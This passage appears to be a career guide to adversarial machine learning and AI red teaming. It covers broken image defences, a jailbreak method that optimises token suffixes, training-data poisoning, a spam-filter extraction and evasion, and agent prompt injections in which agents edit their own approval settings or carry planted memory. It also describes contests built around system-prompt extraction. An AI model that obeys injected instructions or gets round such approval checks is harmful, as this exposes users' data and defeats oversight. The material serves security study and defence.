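In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences whose authors claimed they worked even against an attacker with full access to the model. They left out defences that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

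Some defences did this by changing the image before the model saw it, for instance by rounding each pixel to one of a few values. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But a rounded image looks almost the same as the original. The attacker can therefore run the image through the real defence and then calculate the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. Writing *g* for the rounding and *f* for the model, the approximation is

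∇ₓ *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f*, evaluated at *g*(*x*)

Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The strongest defences in one paper on such transformations had kept accuracy above 60 percent under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to zero by combining this trick with a second one for randomness.

Another defence resized and padded each image at random. The paper that introduced it reported 32.8 percent accuracy against an attack using a small, fixed set of resizings, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". A broader attack is possible because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. An attacker can sample a few random resizings at each step, average their gradients and use the result to adjust the image. Accuracy fell to zero for this defence too.

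In a third example, thermometer encoding, the warning was in the original paper. This defense replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The paper tested it in combination with adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with the correct labels, and reported 80 percent accuracy against an attacker who knew everything about the model. It also reported that adversarial examples built on a different model cut accuracy to 67 percent. An attacker with full knowledge could have used those same examples, so a competent attack with full knowledge should have cut accuracy at least as far.

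The new attack cut accuracy to 30 percent, compared with about 50 percent for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had made the model easier to fool because the model had trained only against a weak attack.

The two defences that survived both used adversarial training. One kept 47 percent accuracy, and the other kept 15 percent under a tighter limit on changes to the image. Both original papers made modest claims and tested their defences against strong attacks.

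All nine groups had claimed that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access. But an attack can fail because the defence works or because the attack is weak, and someone who has spent a year building a defence has little reason to look hard for the second explanation. Athalye and colleagues list some signs of a weak attack. A single-step attack may beat one with many steps, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. The attack may also succeed no more often when it is allowed to make larger changes.

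They also published working versions of the defences with an attack for each, so a student can try to break a defence and then check their work against the published attack.

By 2020, papers on defences routinely tested them with adaptive attacks, but defences that passed these tests could still be broken. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes how to bypass 13 defences that their own developers had tested this way. No single method broke all 13. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, though they wrote this before AI models could do much research of their own.

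Sometimes a student can find the mistake without running anything. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence for a model that reads handwritten digits. Its authors claimed more than 60 percent accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Such an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, which limits any model to about 10 percent accuracy on the ten digits. They also reported higher accuracy with an attack (94 percent) than without one (83 percent). Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and accuracy fell to zero. The authors revised the defence twice, and each time another one-line change broke it.

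To show they have learned this step, a researcher has to break the defence under its own threat model, the description of an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. If that model allows changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, an attack that needs 0.1 doesn't disprove the defence's claim. The attack code should also be public so that the defence's authors can run it and object.

### How Carlini looks for attacks

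In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini describes nearly all gradient attacks as a choice of objective, the number to push up or down, and a choice of optimiser, the procedure for pushing it. Carlini advises starting with the simplest objective because it is easier to see why a simple one has failed.

Carlini had not followed this advice in his 2017 attack. It ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent, plus a 20-round search for the best settings, and he estimates that each refinement added about 5 percent. Aleksander Mądry's group then published projected gradient descent, which worked nearly as well, was far easier to understand, and became the standard.

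The same two choices apply to jailbreaks. Carlini advised on a project that got past a model's refusals by adding a string of tokens to a forbidden request. The usefulness of a model's answer is hard to express as a number, so the researchers instead aimed for a reply that began by agreeing to help, after which the model tended to continue. Tokens can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the researchers used gradients to suggest replacement tokens and ran the model to test them. An attack took an hour or more.

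Carlini also makes rough arguments about what ought to be possible. Early experiments with students in Pittsburgh and Zurich suggested that an attacker needed to control about 0.1 percent of a language model's training data. In the interview, Carlini guessed that this was far too high, because if planting one belief took a thousandth of the data, a model could hold only a thousand beliefs, and models obviously hold more. Souly and colleagues later planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. This supports Carlini's guess but doesn't quite confirm it, since a backdoor isn't a belief.

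Choosing the problem is harder to teach. In *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019*, Carlini (2024) published nearly four years of private notes with comments added in hindsight. About one idea in five became a project. In one note, Carlini proposed treating a model as an unknown function to be learned by querying it, as a cryptographer might treat a cipher, and this led to two papers on model extraction. But Carlini also wrote down the idea of planting a backdoor in a neural network, decided it wouldn't be interesting, and saw other researchers publish it later that year.

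Carlini finishes about one paper in five and begins each with the part most likely to fail. Carlini also tries to avoid picking up a field's bad habits. Membership inference is the problem of telling whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The early methods made little sense to Carlini, who worked out an attack before reading the rest of the literature.

These are Carlini's explanations of a very successful career, and Carlini attributes much of that success to luck. Many other people may have had the same habits but worked on subjects that nobody came to care about. Carlini claims to be better at breaking image defences now than ten years ago, but doesn't expect to win any more awards for it because researchers have explored the subject thoroughly. Breaking image defences is still good practice, but a student who wants to publish something important in 2026 would probably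 do better to apply the same skills to language models and agents.

### Attacking a deployed system and disclosing the flaw

A researcher attacking a commercial system has less to work from than one attacking a published defence, which usually comes with a paper that explains it and often with code. The vendor provides a price list and some documentation, so the researcher has to work out what is behind the API and which features might leak information. The attack also costs money, and other people are using the system at the same time.

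Experience with simpler attacks helps a researcher notice opportunities for new ones. Carlini says the plan to buy expired domains came about by accident. He had just written two papers on poisoning and noticed the opportunity while looking into LAION-5B, a large image dataset. Many people had used such datasets, but few had spent months wondering how an attacker could get bad images into a training set.

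Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developer about a flaw, and allowing time for a fix, before publishing it. Students can practise a mild version when they break an academic defence. Carlini told the researchers who built the 2024 defence about the first two breaks before publishing. When they said that a further fix existed but didn't supply it, Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks, asked the conference chairs for help, and then published. The main harm from publishing was embarrassment, since there was no sign that anyone depended on the defence. With a live product, publishing early can expose customers, and a researcher has to agree on dates, decide what to leave out and delete any data taken.

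The best proof that someone has learned this is that a developer confirms the flaw they reported and changes the product, as OpenAI did after the 2024 extraction attack. Some developers deny a problem or fix it quietly, so a dated report and a record of the correspondence are worth keeping.

### Where the work appears, and shorter ways in

The main security conferences for this research are USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P). SaTML, a newer IEEE conference, focuses on secure and trustworthy machine learning. AISec, a smaller workshop held alongside the security conference ACM CCS, suits a first paper. Researchers also publish many attacks at the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

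Reviewers who know only one field can misjudge work that spans two. Carlini and Wagner planned to submit their 2017 paper to AISec but tried the European version of IEEE S&P instead, which rejected it. As Carlini remembers it, one reviewer wrote a single sentence saying that it wasn't a security paper and belonged at a machine-learning venue. The main IEEE S&P conference then accepted it, and five years later it was the sixth most cited paper ever published at a computer security conference.

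Acceptance isn't proof of quality either. The year before IEEE S&P accepted the defence with the grey-square problem, it accepted another whose authors reported that attacks succeeded only about 30 percent of the time when each pixel could change by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone judging a candidate by a published defence should check whether someone has since broken it. After the 2024 case, Carlini offered to buy dinner for whoever was first to break the next such defence accepted at a top security conference.

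Research fellowships are an option for people who don't want to commit to a doctorate or want to test their interest first. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. Its profile *Nicholas Carlini* lists Carlini, who moved to Anthropic in 2025, as a mentor. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic researchers mentor fellows for about four months. Both programs pay a stipend and cover computing costs, but their terms and size change from one cohort to the next.

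A fellowship is long enough to reproduce an attack and carry out one project, but rarely leaves time to try several ideas that fail first, so the choice of mentor and project matters even more than in a doctorate. Fellows who already know how to train and test models will get much further.

### What this route leaves out

A student can finish a doctorate in adversarial machine learning without mapping a network, hijacking a web session or reading a server log. Most experiments run on the student's own copy of a model. There is no client, so the student never has to work under rules of engagement, the written agreement on what testers may touch and when, and whom they call if something breaks.

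The gap often shows in a paper's threat model. Athalye and colleagues list what an attacker might know: the model's design, its weights, the training method and data, the randomness, and what the model returns to a query. This is a good list for testing a defence, but everything on it concerns the model. They also argue that limiting an attacker's computing power is meaningless, which is right for an attacker who holds a copy of the weights. But an attacker who has to query a live service faces spending limits, monitoring and account bans, and a paper that assumes a million free queries leaves out a large part of the attack.

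Papers that assume the attacker controls the training data have the same gap, as do those that assume an altered image must look untouched. Carlini regrets that the 2017 paper covered only small changes to images. In many real attacks, nobody compares the input with an original, so the attacker can alter the input freely or create a new one.

The last part of Carlini's dissertation shows how knowledge of software can help in studying a model that detects malware from the files a program opens. Because malware has to keep working, Carlini assumed that an attacker could add behaviour but not remove any. Adding three harmless file accesses to each program cut the share of malware that an ordinary model caught to below 10 percent. Carlini then built a model in which extra behaviour can never make a program look safer, which rules out this attack. But when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless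 programs, the new model caught only 33 percent of malware.

A machine-learning researcher can start learning offensive security by building a small web application with user accounts, a database and a language model that can call tools, then trying to steal one user's data from another user's account. This soon involves sessions, permissions and logs, which a web security course will explain. Showing a penetration tester the threat model before the experiments start also helps. The tester should ask how the attacker would get each thing the threat model assumes they have. "We assume it" is sometimes a fair answer, but the paper should then state the assumption.

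Rules of engagement are harder to learn alone. The best way to learn them is to join an authorised test as a junior member, from the first call with the client to the final report. A redacted report on a flaw that the researcher found in ordinary software, and that the client fixed, would show an employer more than another paper on image classifiers.

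## Entering from penetration testing

Penetration testers who want to attack models usually lack experience training them and measuring what they do. Two projects show how testers have gained that experience without a doctorate. In 2019, the security consultants Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied part of a commercial spam filter. In 2020, Johann Rehberger, an experienced red teamer, built an image classifier in order to attack it, and in 2025 he spent a month publishing flaws in AI products.

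### Copying a spam filter from its own scores

Pearce and Landers worked at a consultancy called Silent Break Security. A speaker biography from the time, BSidesLV's *Will Pearce*, lists machine learning last among Pearce's interests, after malware development and Windows techniques. Pearce and Landers targeted Proofpoint Email Protection, which companies use to filter incoming mail. It wrote its spam scores into each message's headers, the lines of technical information sent with an email, so customers could see how it had rated the message.

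Outsiders don't normally see the headers in which a recipient's email filter records its scores. But if someone writes to an address that doesn't exist, the company's mail server may return the message as undeliverable with those headers attached. The sender can then pair the message's text with its scores, and a few thousand such pairs make a training set.

Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published the scored emails and code from their project, Proof Pudding, to accompany a conference talk. PromptRiskDB's case study *ProofPoint Evasion* describes the steps. The email headers contained several scores, so the two consultants first used simple correlations to find one that reflected the filter's overall rating of an email. They chose mlxlogscore, which usually ranged from 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer messages.

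They then converted each email into a "bag of words", a count of how often each word appears, regardless of order. They trained a small neural network to predict the score from these counts. With this copy on their own machine, they could search for words that pushed the score up or down. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly. Finally, they used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

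Researchers had shown in 2004 that innocent words could get spam past a filter. Pearce and Landers's copy of the email filter made the right words much easier to find, because a tester can score a million drafts on it without sending any. The copy only had to rank emails in roughly the same order as the original, whereas the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models recovered actual weights.

An introductory course covers all the machine learning used in this project. It took more skill to see that a number in a mail header could serve as a training label. In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk for security professionals, Pearce and Severi (2021) advise testers to look for this kind of leak, including "numeric values in seemingly arbitrary places". Pearce was by then leading a red team at Microsoft, and Severi was a doctoral student.

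### The low severity score and Proofpoint's reply

MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs CVE, a public list of known security flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, published in March 2020, rates the Proofpoint flaw at 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. A standard formula adds a score for how easily someone can exploit the flaw to a score for the damage, then rounds up. The attacker needs no account and no help from the victim, but the attack is complicated, so the flaw scores about 2.2 for ease of exploitation. It scores about 1.4 for damage because the only harm counted is a small loss of confidentiality, since the attacker learns something about the filter.

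According to the same record, the attacker's goal is to deliver malicious emails, but the rating doesn't account for this. Adding a small loss of integrity, on the grounds that an attacker can now steer the filter's scores, would raise the rating to 4.8, or medium. The low number is therefore partly due to a choice about what to count, and an employer who sees it on a CV shouldn't take it as a measure of the work.

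In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepts that the flaw affected every version of Email Protection but argues that the copy was of little use to an attacker. Pearce and Landers had copied the MLX engine, which detected only spam, and the company had other defences against viruses and malware. The mlxlogscore was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block messages. The vast majority of customers also ran a newer engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy trained on a batch of old scores wouldn't predict its results. Proofpoint recommended a setting that rejects mail to non-existent addresses before it can bounce. Customers could also remove the header without making the filter less effective.

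AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the malicious emails as going undetected and treats a low score as enough to mark a message as spam. Proofpoint has an interest in playing down the flaw, but it also knows how its product uses the score. Neither AVID nor PromptRiskDB gives the number of malicious emails that reached an inbox. There is good evidence that Pearce and Landers copied the product's scoring and learned to raise an email's score, but much weaker evidence that their emails would have got past the whole product as most customers ran it. A tester working on a client's system could settle this by sending the emails to a real inbox behind all the client's filters.

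### Building a classifier in order to attack it

Rehberger had already written a book on red teaming when he began to study machine learning. He took Andrew Ng's online course and others from deeplearning.ai, Ng's teaching company. *Husky AI*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how he then wrote a neural network in Python himself before using a machine-learning library. He even wrote the code for backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradients. He liked this approach because it showed him what the libraries do.

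He then used TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, to train a model to detect huskies in photographs. He collected about 1,300 pictures of huskies and 3,000 of other things through Bing's image search. His first model had a single layer and was about 62 percent accurate. A convolutional network, which applies filters that pick out features such as pointed ears, raised accuracy to the mid-70s. Randomly rotating, flipping and distorting the training pictures to add variety raised it to about 84 percent.

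Rehberger put the model behind a web API and worked out how someone might attack it. In Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, he reports that Microsoft's threat-modelling software listed 96 threats, many of them repetitive. He picked nine to turn into attacks. Three involved sending images to the model. The other six included stealing or changing the model file, tampering with the training images and planting code in a software library. Most of these six began with gaining access to a machine or an account.

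Rehberger started with the inputs a software tester would try first. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* describes the results. The model correctly rejected a black image but accepted a white one as a husky. It also accepted between 30 and 40 of the 256 plain shades from black to white, and many images made of random pixels. He trained it on some of these images with the correct label and then tried 100,000 new random ones. None passed as a husky, and the highest score was about 30 percent.

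Embrace The Red had also limited how often anyone could use the API, so in the next round he allowed only about ten queries for each method. The best purely random image scored 24 percent. Varying its colours raised the score to just under 50 percent, and another way of adding noise raised it to 81 percent. After he trained the model on the three winning images, the scores fell to about a tenth of a percent.

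Rehberger went on to alter real photographs, steal the model file, plant backdoors in it and train a second network to generate fake huskies. He also found a flaw in a popular programming tool for data scientists that let an attacker run code on their computers. He came second in a Microsoft contest for evading malware detectors, where he added digital signatures to the files. The dates in *Huskyai*, an index under his online name, wunderwuzzi, show that the main series took about three months in the autumn of 2020. The whole project took longer because the courses came first.

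A red teamer needed no new skills for many of these attacks. In his overview of the *Machine Learning Attack Series*, Rehberger concludes that weak access controls and exposed passwords are likely to help an attacker against AI systems too. But he could judge what a stolen or altered model file was worth because he had trained the model himself.

### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published a post nearly every day about security flaws in AI products, most of them agents that write and run code. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, covering ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Cursor, Devin, Windsurf and others, some of them several times. The last post demonstrates a research virus that spreads between agents. Rehberger spent $500 of his own money testing Devin.

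In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first 15 posts and found the same few problems repeatedly. Every attack began with a prompt injection, for example in a web page or a bug report. If the agent could also see secrets and contact the internet, it could send the secrets to the attacker. Some products asked the user to approve risky actions, but the agent could edit the settings file that controlled those approvals. In the worst combination, which Rehberger calls the "AI Kill Chain", an injected instruction gets an agent to misuse its permissions, and the agent then uses a tool without waiting for approval.

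The vendors fixed some of the flaws, but Willison found "an alarming number of cases" in which a vendor still hadn't fixed the flaw after 90 or 120 days. He suspects most of these flaws would have been hard to fix without making the product much less useful.

*Agentic ProbLLMs*, a February 2026 conference paper on the project, reports more than two dozen previously unknown flaws in total and traces them to recurring design failures. Developers relied on a model's output as a security control, did too little to isolate agents from the rest of the computer, and left out human approval. In some agents, an attacker could also plant instructions in long-term memory, where they would affect later sessions. The paper warns that the industry is getting used to insecure designs and leaving users to deal with the risk.

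Rehberger's results show that one person, using almost no mathematics, can find serious flaws in products from several of the largest AI companies. One flaw, a faulty check on which folders a program could open, is familiar from ordinary software, and another researcher had reported it independently. Rehberger chose the products himself, so his results can't show what share of all coding agents are vulnerable.

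Rehberger probably didn't need to build a husky detector to find many of the 2025 flaws, since a good web tester who had spent a few weeks with agents could have found them. Experience building models matters more for projects such as Proof Pudding, where someone has to train a model and decide whether it is a good copy.

### An order of study

Pearce's and Rehberger's cases suggest a sensible order of study for someone who can already program and attack ordinary systems. But neither of them set out to design a course, and because both succeeded, their cases can't show how many testers tried something similar and gave up.

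The first project should be a small classifier, written once by hand and once with a library. The learner should keep some data out of training and choose one metric for comparing versions. In Embrace The Red's *The machine learning pipeline and attacks*, Rehberger treats choosing a metric as part of defining the first model, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change has helped. The learner has finished this stage when they can explain why one version does better than another.

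The next step is to put the model behind an API, write a threat model and attack the whole system. Blank and random inputs are the best starting point, followed by published methods. When an attack works, the learner fixes the weakness and attacks again with new inputs. This is much easier on a system the learner owns, because there is no client to disturb and the learner can look inside to check a guess.

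After that, the learner can act as an outsider and copy the model using only its outputs, an attack called model extraction. Pearce and Severi recommend it as the basic attack to try whenever the tester can send inputs and see outputs. They rank a score for every label as the most useful output, followed by a label with a score, then a bare label. The learner can judge the copy by how often it agrees with the original on new inputs and how often an attack that fools the copy also fools the original.

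Building a small agent with a few tools and some private data would make sense only after that. Most of a tester's existing knowledge applies to agents, so starting with them and skipping the rest may be reasonable for someone who will only test chatbots and agents for clients. Someone who wants to work on extraction or poisoning should instead go on to reproduce a published attack, as a doctoral student would.

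### Courses and certificates

The courses for penetration testers differ mainly in how much they teach about models. NVIDIA's AI red team taught a two-day class at the security conference Black Hat in 2023, with more than 20 interactive notebooks and 200 slides. It covered topics from NumPy, a basic library for numerical work, to attacks on large language models. NVIDIA admits that "it was a lot" and says most attendees were beginners. Students also asked many questions about reshaping, or rearranging arrays of numbers into the shape a model requires, a step where code often breaks.

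NVIDIA taught the next year's version with the AI security company Dreadnode (NVIDIA, 2024). It began with PyTorch, another machine-learning library, then covered evasion, extraction, poisoning and methods for recovering training data. In the labs, students misled image classifiers and poisoned training data. There is also a self-paced version, *Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning*. Of the courses here, NVIDIA's is the closest to what Pearce and Rehberger taught themselves, though a two-day course can't teach everything Rehberger learned over months. It would work well as an introduction to the subject, or as practice for someone who has already trained a few models.

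OffSec, a company known for its hands-on hacking exams, launched its AI-300 course in March 2026. The course starts at $1,749 and contains 50 to 100 hours of material. Its syllabus (OffSec, 2026) has 11 modules, mostly on agents, the document stores that supply them with information, and the servers they run on. One module covers embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text, and how to recover private data from them. No module is about training a model. OffSec expects students to have solid security skills and "a basic familiarity with AI systems".

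In the 24-hour exam for OffSec's *AI-300*, candidates attack a simulated company and document what they find. The exam leads to two credentials. According to OffSec, the OSAI never expires, but the OSAI+ lapses after three years unless the holder continues training.

SANS, another large training company, offers SEC536, a course on penetration testing for AI systems. It has three sections and 15 labs and prepares students for the GAIPT certificate. The course starts with how models process input, then covers attacks through prompts and documents, infrastructure, and agents. Like AI-300, it mostly extends penetration testing to a new kind of target.

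The companies make large claims for these products. OffSec's press release *Introducing OSAI* (2026) calls its certificate "the definitive antidote to superficial understanding". SANS promises that its students will be able to reduce risk before a first incident. Passing a supervised 24-hour exam is decent evidence that someone can break into a realistic system under pressure, but an exam in attacking agents can't show that they know how to design an experiment. Showing that certificate holders understand AI systems better than other testers would require comparing the two groups on work that the course didn't prepare them for.

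OffSec's *Careers in Offensive AI Security* (2026) calls the move into AI "evolutionary, not revolutionary" for experienced testers. OffSec sells training for the move, so it has a reason to make it sound manageable. Rehberger's 2025 findings support this claim for AI agents. An employer who needs someone to measure the effects of poisoned data should ask for more than a certificate, for example a model the candidate trained and attacked, along with the code and failed attempts.

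### Mistakes that testers bring with them

Some testers report one lucky success against a model as if it were a reliable result. But if an attack works once in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 45 percent. Rehberger found that his third method's results varied greatly with the starting image, yet the scores he compared all came from one image. They prove that the model could be fooled, but not that the third method is better than the second. To compare the methods, he would have had to run both from, say, 50 different images with the same number of queries and count the successes.

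The same mistake can make a fix look better than it is. Rehberger trained his model on three winning images and got very low scores when he tested again, but a model can learn to reject three particular images and still accept similar ones. In his earlier test, he might have concluded that the model was safe from guessing after 100,000 random images failed, but slightly cleverer guesses soon got through a model with the same kind of fix. A reader should be suspicious of a report that includes a screenshot but not the number of attempts, or that tests a fix only on the inputs used to make it.

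Some testers also forget to measure what happens without the attack, so a single percentage reported without a comparison is a warning sign. If a malicious email scores 700 after a tester adds harmless words, the result means nothing without the original email's score. Rehberger thought 62 percent accuracy was good for a first model, but about 70 percent of the pictures he collected weren't huskies. If his test pictures had the same mix, a program that always answered "not a husky" would have been more accurate. An elaborate attack that gets noise classified as a "husky" is also less impressive when a plain white square gets the same result.

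It is harder to notice when a tester doesn't know why an attack works. Rehberger's code for his third method adds values as high as 250 to pixels that may already be near the maximum of 255, and never caps the total. Some of the successes may therefore have come from how the software handled impossible pixel values, and have little to do with the noise he meant to test. Capping the values and rerunning the attack would show whether they did. Similarly, the word "tyson" in Proof Pudding could have scored well because of some accident in the emails the consultants collected. They could check by adding only that word to a fresh set of emails and comparing the real filter's scores before and after.

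Pearce and Severi warn of the opposite error, in which a good attack seems to fail. If a tester makes tiny changes to an image and saves it as a JPG, the compression wipes them out. Somebody who has only learned to run the tool may then report that the model is robust. Automated tools make it easier to report results without understanding the attack. NVIDIA's garak, for example, could already run nearly 120 kinds of attack on a language model in 2024 and report which ones worked. An interviewer can ask a candidate to pick one success from such a report and name a small change that would make the attack fail. Someone who understands the attack can usually name one, and trying it takes a few minutes.

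## Entering through competitions and bug bounties

Contests and bug bounties are open to people who have neither a doctorate nor a job in security. Contest organisers prepare AI systems for entrants to attack, while companies that run bug bounties pay outsiders who report flaws in their real products. Both give newcomers permission to attack a system, and may give them a result to show an employer.

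### How a contest works

In a traditional capture the flag (CTF) contest, players solve a challenge by finding a hidden string, called the flag. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and Hack The Box, a training company, used this format for a ten-day AI contest in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 of them played. About 98 percent of players solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34 percent solved the last one.

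Because a language model's replies vary, someone who sends the same prompt a thousand times may get the flag by luck. Some AI contests therefore count attempts as well as captured flags.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the full rules of a contest held at the SaTML conference. The flag was a six-character secret in the model's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Teams first built defences, which could include up to 512 characters of instructions, a short program that edited the model's replies, and a second prompt that had a model check or rewrite those replies. A model that refuses every request never leaks anything, so the organisers also tested whether each defended model still answered ordinary questions. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences.

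Attackers could then practise on each defence as much as they liked, with random secrets. In the scored phase the secret was fixed, every new chat cost points, and a team had ten guesses. If a team used *c* chats to get the secret, earned a bonus *b* for being early, and was one of *n* teams to succeed, its score for that defence was

score = (max(0, 1050 − 50*c*) + *b*) × 0.85ⁿ

The first team to break a defence got a bonus of 200 points, the second usually 100 and the third 50. Suppose team A breaks a defence first, using three chats, and team B breaks it second, using five. Team A scores (1050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85², or about 795, and team B scores about 650. If eight more teams then break the same defence, team A's score falls to about 217. A team therefore gains most by breaking defences that almost no other team breaks.

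### The main contests

The 163 teams registered for the SaTML contest produced 137,063 attack chats. Attackers broke every defence at least once. The three best attacks and the three best defences won cash and travel grants, and the organisers published the chats, the defences and the platform's code.

HackAPrompt was larger and simpler. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports more than 2,800 entrants and over 600,000 prompts. Each of the competition's ten levels gave a model a task such as translation, and entrants had to use a single message to make it output a set phrase instead, such as "I have been PWNED". The organisers wrote the defences themselves.

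In 2024, the AI Village, a volunteer group at the hacker conference DEF CON, ran a contest that was closer to professional work and gave entrants more practice in writing for a developer than these other contests did. Entrants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and wrote reports on them. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how a panel of the developer's representatives, helped by volunteers who took the entrants' side, talked entrants through the problems in their reports until the reports were closer to acceptable.

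Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests for prize money on its Arena website. In one scenario from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an entrant persuades an AI medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. A later contest covered indirect prompt injection, with 37 target behaviours and 13 models from nine developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) explains that the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each entrant, so that people wouldn't all attack the model they expected to be weakest.

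Gray Swan now holds these contests often enough for someone to enter several in a year. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November, lists a round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty with large prizes for injections against agents as companies deploy them. Reflection, one of the sponsors, calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

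| Contest | Scale | What an entrant had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | 2,800+ entrants, 600,000+ prompts | A set phrase in the model's reply |
| SaTML, 2024 | 163 teams, 137,063 chats | A secret, in as few chats as possible |
| AI Village at DEF CON, 2024 | One model, two days | A written report that satisfied a panel |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box, 2025 | 504 registered, 217 active | A flag for each of 11 challenges |
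| Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | 13 models, 37 behaviours | A harmful action by an agent |

### What the bug bounties pay for

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI's explanation that such problems are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". A newcomer who learned to attack models through jailbreaking contests may therefore have no findings that these programmes would pay for.

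As of May 2026, Anthropic's public bug bounty programme covers its infrastructure and code. A report must include a working proof of concept, and only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Anthropic also warns in the rules that it is already reworking the prompt that asks users of Claude Code, its programming agent, to approve commands. It will probably close new reports of ways around that prompt as duplicates, so a researcher who looks for one could lose weeks of work.

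OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety. The safety bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), pays for prompt injections that make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the victim's data. The injection has to work at least half the time. Ten successes in 20 attempts wouldn't establish this, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. Fifteen successes in 20 would be better evidence, with a range of about 51 to 91 percent.

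The forum post calls this requirement far too strict, because a flaw that works in only one scenario can still do substantial damage. It also quotes the detailed rules, which are softer and accept less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show the result wasn't a fluke. Under either wording, the entrant has to count failures, which many contests don't require.

Google's AI bounty ranks flaws by their consequences and the importance of the product. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* gives the main rates. An attack that makes a flagship product take harmful actions can earn $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. Leaking sensitive data earns up to $15,000. Stealing a model may need the most mathematics of these attacks, but it earns at most $5,000. According to the forum post, model theft means taking a model's complete,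 confidential parameters, so recovering only the last layer, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2024, might not qualify.

| Programme | Who can take part | Top payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | Anyone the rules allow | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety flaws in products | Anyone the rules allow | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants and invited researchers | $35,000 |
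| Google, AI flaws | Anyone the rules allow | $30,000 with bonuses |

The two private programmes do pay for jailbreaks, but only universal ones, which get a model to answer a whole range of dangerous questions. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 in July. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an earlier round, and according to the forum post, its current maximum is $35,000. Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement.

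Maximum rewards are a poor guide to typical payments. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reports that OpenAI raised its maximum security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. About a year later, Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found that the security programme had paid for 417 flaws, with an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months. The safety programme's first two rewards averaged $500. By the time of the forum post, it had paid six rewards, with a recent average of $250. The best guess in the post is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, though it also suggests that few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was keeping payments down.

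Google's payments for AI flaws have grown quickly from a low base. It received about 150 reports in 2024 and paid $55,000, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts the 2025 figure at $890,000, including $350,000 from the dedicated AI programme Google launched that October. One event in Tokyo paid more than $400,000 for just over 70 reports, according to Security Cyber's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. If the $890,000 includes that event, people who didn't attend shared only about half of it.

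### What a part-time entrant might earn

The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) drew more than 500 people and awarded seven prizes totaling $14,600, an average of about $2,086 each. First place paid $8,000, second $3,500 and third $1,500, and the other four prizes ranged from $600 down to $250.

This example assumes a strong entrant with a 10 percent chance of finishing in the top seven, with each of those places equally likely. The average person in a field of 500 has a 1.4 percent chance. The example also assumes that the entrant sends six bounty reports a year and receives two rewards, each equal to OpenAI's average in early 2026.

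| Source | Calculation | Expected income per year |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | 4 × 10% × $2,086 | $834 |
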